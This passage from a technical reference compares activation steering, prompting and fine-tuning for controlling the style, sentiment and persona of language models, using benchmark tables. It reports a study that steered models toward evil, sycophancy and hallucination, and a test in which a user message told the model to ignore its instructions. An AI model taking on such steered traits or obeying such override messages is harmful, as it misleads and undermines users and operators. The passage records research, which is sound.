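| Second vector | At least 400 scored texts per property, and a search for the layer and strength | One more vector addition, plus a way to detect the lost property | Formality, reasoning, repetition and others, after steering behaviour or opinion |
| Condition | Examples of the condition, a threshold and a choice of layers | A comparison with the condition vector | Refusal |
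| Adaptive strength (Vogels and colleagues) | Hidden states from enough texts to estimate their distribution | A new strength for each input | Accuracy on classification tasks, and coherence |
| Affine map | Texts with and without the property | A multiplication and an addition per entry, or a full matrix product | Toxicity, emotion, personality |
| Rotation | A plane or target direction, and an angle | A small rotation | Emotion, personality |
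| CCS | Labelled texts for several classes, and values for k and r | The same as ordinary steering | Emotion, personality |

All of these methods except the full affine matrix need little computation during generation. Checking the results takes much more. Adarsh and colleagues used about 500 hours of GPU time for their experiments, in addition to the judge model that scored every text. A user can reuse the finished vectors, but a new trait or model requires another round of scoring to find out what else has changed.

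## Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

A current chat model will usually write more cheerfully if the user asks it to. An instruction takes a minute to write and works on any such model, so steering is only worth using if it offers something an instruction doesn't.

In their main tests of LM-Steer, Han and colleagues included only one prompted model, a version of T5 with 780 million weights, which is a weak baseline by today's standards. They told it to complete each sentence with a positive sentiment. After neutral openings, 68 percent of T5's continuations were positive, compared with 91 percent for LM-Steer. After negative openings, the figures were 15 percent for T5 and 41 percent for LM-Steer.

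The fine-tuned baseline was worse. After LoRA training for positive sentiment, GPT-2 Large continued neutral openings positively only 27 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent before this training, and its perplexity was 159. The training had presumably gone wrong, so this result is weak evidence about how well fine-tuning works.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger comparison, run on the chat versions of Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion weights. The researchers took their concepts from sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few features chosen from many thousands. A language model had already written a short description of each feature, and they sampled 500 descriptions for each of two layers in each model.

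For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers that incorporated the concept, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary answers. These answers were the training data for the steering and fine-tuning methods. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction about the concept, which was placed before the user's request.

Each steering method then answered ten everyday requests per concept, five to choose the steering strength and five for the final score. A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the concept (a), for relevance to the request (b) and for fluency (c). The overall score is their harmonic mean:

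score = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

An answer with 2 for concept and fluency but 1 for relevance scores 1.5. An answer with a zero on any of the three scores zero, so repeating "Golden Gate Bridge" earns nothing. These are the averages over both models and all four layers:

| Method | Score (0 to 2) |
| --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 |
| LoRA | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a learned vector | 0.543 |
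| Difference of means | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |

Full fine-tuning scored 0.676, but that score covers only the smaller model and 20 concepts. Most of prompting's lead comes from the larger model, where it scored about 1.07. On the smaller model, prompting scored 0.70 to 0.73, about the same as LoReFT.

LoReFT is the best steering method in the table. Wu, Arora and colleagues class it as fine-tuning, but it meets this reference's definition of steering because it leaves the model's weights frozen and learns an edit to the hidden states of the prompt's tokens.

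Difference of means did badly at steering even though it was among the best methods for detecting whether a text contained a concept. This agrees with Billa's finding that information in the hidden states isn't always usable for steering.

AxBench is an imperfect guide to style because, as Wu, Arora and colleagues acknowledge, its concept descriptions lean towards individual words and miss more abstract properties. A prompt can name a word or a topic directly.

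The low score for sparse autoencoders is also open to challenge. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched features to the tags on Stack Exchange posts instead of relying on automatic descriptions, and chose a separate strength for each feature. Their features scored close to LoRA but below prompting. They also discarded features that a preliminary test marked as poor for steering, so their result is closer to a best case than an average one. They remark that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, since developers train these models to follow instructions. This objection is relevant to judging the science of steering, but not to choosing a method.

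### How far the gap has closed

Some of the low scores in AxBench reflect poor training. A plain learned vector scored 0.024 at layer 20 of the larger model. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 0.788 for the same kind of vector, trained with randomly varied steering strength and a wider search for good settings.

They then changed the training objective. Their method, RePS, uses two answers to the same request x: y_c, which contains the concept, and y, which doesn't. With the vector in place, training increases

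Δ = (β / |y_c|) log P(y_c | x) − (1 / |y|) log P(y | x)

where |y| is the length of an answer in tokens. Dividing by length stops a long answer from looking improbable merely because it is long. The weight β is at least 1, and it grows when the unsteered model finds the answer with the concept unlikely. A second term does the reverse: it removes the vector's direction from the hidden states and trains the model to prefer the ordinary answer. RePS raised the score from 0.788 to 0.892, against 1.075 for prompting.

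Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, started from what a prompt does inside the model. They ran the same answer through a model with and without the instruction and subtracted one set of hidden states from the other. The instruction changed some tokens a great deal and others hardly at all, whereas an ordinary steering vector pushes every token equally. Their PSR methods therefore use

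h ← h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · v

The middle part is the gate, which sets the steering strength for each token. The most successful version, A-PSR, trains w, b and v at every layer to make the steered hidden states match the prompted ones.

The table gives AxBench scores for concepts from layer 20 of the Gemma 2 models and for 100 concepts on two Gemma 3 models. A dash means these papers give no score for that combination.

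| Method | Gemma 2, 2B | Gemma 2, 9B | Gemma 3, 12B | Gemma 3, 27B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 | – | – |
| RePS vector, one layer | 0.606 | 0.892 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| Constant vectors, every layer | 0.783 | 1.053 | – | – |
| A-PSR, every layer | 0.871 | 1.120 | – | – |
| LoRA trained with RePS | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.950 | 0.982 |

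Steering has closed the gap with prompting on the Gemma 2 models. Most of the gain comes from constant vectors trained to imitate a prompt at every layer, and the gate adds a little more. On Gemma 3, a RePS vector reaches about 82 percent of prompting's score, roughly the same proportion as on the 9B model. These papers don't test whether A-PSR would do better there.

A-PSR's win on the 2B model came with a noticeable drop in relevance. The trained methods also have an advantage in AxBench, because they learn from answers by GPT-4o-mini, while the prompted Gemma has to write its own. Heyman and Vandeputte's persona tests avoid this, since each model learned from its own prompted answers. They steered towards evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and compared trait scores at the coherence that prompting achieved:

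| Method | Llama 3.2, 3B | Llama 3.1, 8B | Qwen2.5, 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| A-PSR | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

A-PSR's lead is clear only for Qwen. The simple vector that most of the style studies use is far behind in all three models.

The ranking of fine-tuning is less settled. On the 2B model, LoRA scored about 0.64 in the original AxBench tests and 0.79 with RePS. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) gives 0.914, higher than any method in the table, and 0.867 for what it calls a shift adapter. LoRA did badly on the larger models, but Wu, Yu and colleagues say a more exhaustive search for training settings might improve its results.

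### Sentiment and style

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has the comparison closest to everyday style control. It covers the domains of sentiment, personality and language features such as redundancy, each tested at three levels of detail. For sentiment, the broadest level might be enthusiasm, the middle level enthusiasm shown through celebratory emphasis, and the narrowest level using the word "hooray". Each domain has eight targets at each level.

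A judge scored the target, instruction-following and fluency from 0 to 4, and the figures below are harmonic means for sentiment in Gemma 2 9B:

| Method | Broad | Middle | Narrow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsteered | 1.61 | 1.40 | 0.00 |
| Prompt | 3.18 | 3.39 | 2.99 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.35 | 3.24 | 2.71 |
| Difference of means | 2.92 | 2.68 | 0.08 |
| RePS | 3.21 | 2.53 | 1.64 |

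Steering is competitive at making text enthusiastic but poor at producing a particular word. It has the same difficulty with rhyme. The weakness with particular words matters little in practice, because anyone who wants a word can ask for it in the prompt.

For broad sentiment, the RePS vector beat the plain prompt only in Gemma, by 0.03. The plain prompt led by 0.18 in Qwen2.5 7B and by 0.56 in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering did better on broad features of language, where at least one vector beat the plain prompt in all three models, although a prompt with three examples beat steering in Llama.

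Across all domains and levels in Gemma, prompting averaged 3.10, RePS 2.56 and difference of means 1.98. Xu and colleagues did not test A-PSR, which matched prompting on AxBench, so it remains untested on this harder set of targets.

### When the steer and the prompt disagree

Han and colleagues ran a small test combining LM-Steer with instructions. They had ChatGPT write ten instructions, which they describe as strongly positive, and GPT-J generated 25 tokens after each. Without steering, 94.0 percent of the output was positive. Positive steering raised this to 97.2 percent, and negative steering lowered it to 82.8 percent.

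Steering therefore still has an effect when it opposes the prompt, but the prompt usually determines the sentiment. Negative steering raised the share of text that wasn't positive from 6.0 to 17.2 percent, which left more than four fifths of the text positive. For a harsh review, changing the prompt is the better first step.

The ten instructions described as "strongly positive" all mix praise and criticism. One calls for a critique of *Pride and Prejudice* that emphasises the novel's flaws in an appreciative tone. Some of the negative output may therefore be criticism that the prompt requested. GPT-J is also not a chat model, and some of its outputs continue the instruction instead of following it. In one, it writes that the rest of the review is up to the reader. Han and colleagues report neither the steering value nor a fluency score for this test, so it can't show how strong steering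 would have to be to overcome a prompt, or how that would affect the text.

Wu, Yu and colleagues studied a similar conflict in chat models, trying to suppress 20 rule-based features while the user's message told the model to ignore its instructions. A written rule placed before the message scored 0.427 out of 2 in Gemma 3 12B and 0.275 in the 27B model. A RePS vector scored 0.870 and 0.734. The larger model was better at following instructions, including the user's instruction to break the rule.

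Without an attack, prompting was better at suppressing the ordinary AxBench concepts, scoring 1.297 against steering's 1.035 in the 12B model. When the attack consisted of many examples of rule-breaking, repeating the written rule after the user's message worked about as well as the steering vector. A company that wants its assistant to stay polite when customers try to make it swear still has a reason to consider steering, but it would need to test politeness separately, because the rules in this test resembled formatting instructions.

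### Adding a vector to a prompt

A user doesn't have to choose between the two. Stolfo and colleagues (2025) combined written instructions with difference-of-means vectors, adjusting the strength at each token so that the hidden state reached the average level of the training examples along the vector. Heyman and Vandeputte reran this method and compared it with S-PSR, the single-layer version of their own. The test covers 12 kinds of formatting instruction, and a script checks whether the model obeyed. Each cell gives the percentage obeyed, then coherence out of 100:

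| Model | Prompt alone | Prompt and Stolfo's vector | Prompt and S-PSR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3-mini | 72.5 / 84.6 | 81.7 / 79.3 | 89.8 / 82.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 66.8 / 88.6 | 79.0 / 84.0 | 83.2 / 84.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.8 / 81.5 | 62.5 / 80.6 | 85.5 / 75.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.7 / 94.8 | 88.7 / 94.6 | 93.1 / 94.6 |

The combination beat the prompt in every case, though usually with some loss of coherence. Gemma 2 9B gained 7 points from S-PSR with almost no loss of coherence, while Mistral gained 24 points but lost 6 points of coherence.

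Without the written instruction, Stolfo's vectors reached only 20 to 39 percent and S-PSR 55 to 66 percent. Five of the 12 kinds of instruction contain a detail, such as the number of sections, that a single vector for "use sections" can't encode. The prompt supplies the detail, and the vector makes the model more likely to comply. The same combination might work for tone, with the prompt describing the situation and the vector adding warmth. Steering also reinforced the prompt in GPT-J, but the rise was small, from 94.0 to 97.2 percent, and the prompt alone had left little room for improvement.

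### Testing the other advantages

Diallo and colleagues argue that prompts lack a single number for setting intensity, and their human ratings show that steering has one. Adjusting steering strength works only over a limited range. In AxBench, relevance fell for every method as the strength increased, and in the earlier layers the concept score eventually fell too. Xu and colleagues found the best compromise at moderate strengths, with the clearest gains for broad targets. Both studies used only one setting for the prompt, so neither shows whether asking for "slightly warmer" or "much warmer" text would give a user similar control.

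Diallo and colleagues also argue that a vector can capture what distinguishes one collection of texts from another, even if nobody can describe the difference. This is plausible, and AxBench doesn't test it, because every concept there starts as a written description. But A-PSR learns from prompted behaviour, so it needs a description as well. The vectors that need only a collection of texts are differences of means, which did much worse. A prompt can also include samples of the style instead of describing it. A fair test would make a vector from some of one person's letters, put the same letters in a prompt, and ask readers which output sounds more like the writer.

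Steering adds no tokens to the prompt. The instructions in AxBench-style tests average 93 tokens, according to *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), while answers from the Gemma 2 models are limited to 128. In a long conversation, one instruction at the start takes up a much smaller share of the text. The saving matters most for a service that handles many short requests, or when the alternative is a prompt full of examples.

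**Persistence.** There is little evidence that a steering vector's effect lasts longer than an instruction's in a long conversation. Xu and colleagues tested only single replies. Of the steering methods that Xenos and colleagues tried over 20 turns, only CCS had a steady effect.

Steering has a practical advantage over fine-tuning for a service that offers many styles. Wu, Yu and colleagues note that such a service can't merge a separate LoRA module for each style into one model, and that swapping the modules in and out takes extra computation. A steering vector is only a list of numbers for each layer it acts on.

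### Preparation and access

Better steering vectors take more work to make than simple ones. To find good settings, Wu, Yu and colleagues used 72 training runs for each combination of method and objective on the Gemma 2 models and 168 on Gemma 3. Heyman and Vandeputte generated 1,000 prompted answers for each persona trait before filtering out the failures. Each new trait or model requires this work again. A prompt can be copied to another model in seconds, though it may need rewording.

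Steering also requires the ability to change a model's hidden states while it runs. These studies all steered models with downloadable weights, including Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi models, so anyone with the hardware to run one can add a vector to its hidden states. A customer of a hosted service can do this only if the provider accepts custom vectors or lets customers run their own code inside the model. If the service returns only text, the customer can use only prompting and whatever fine-tuning the provider sells.
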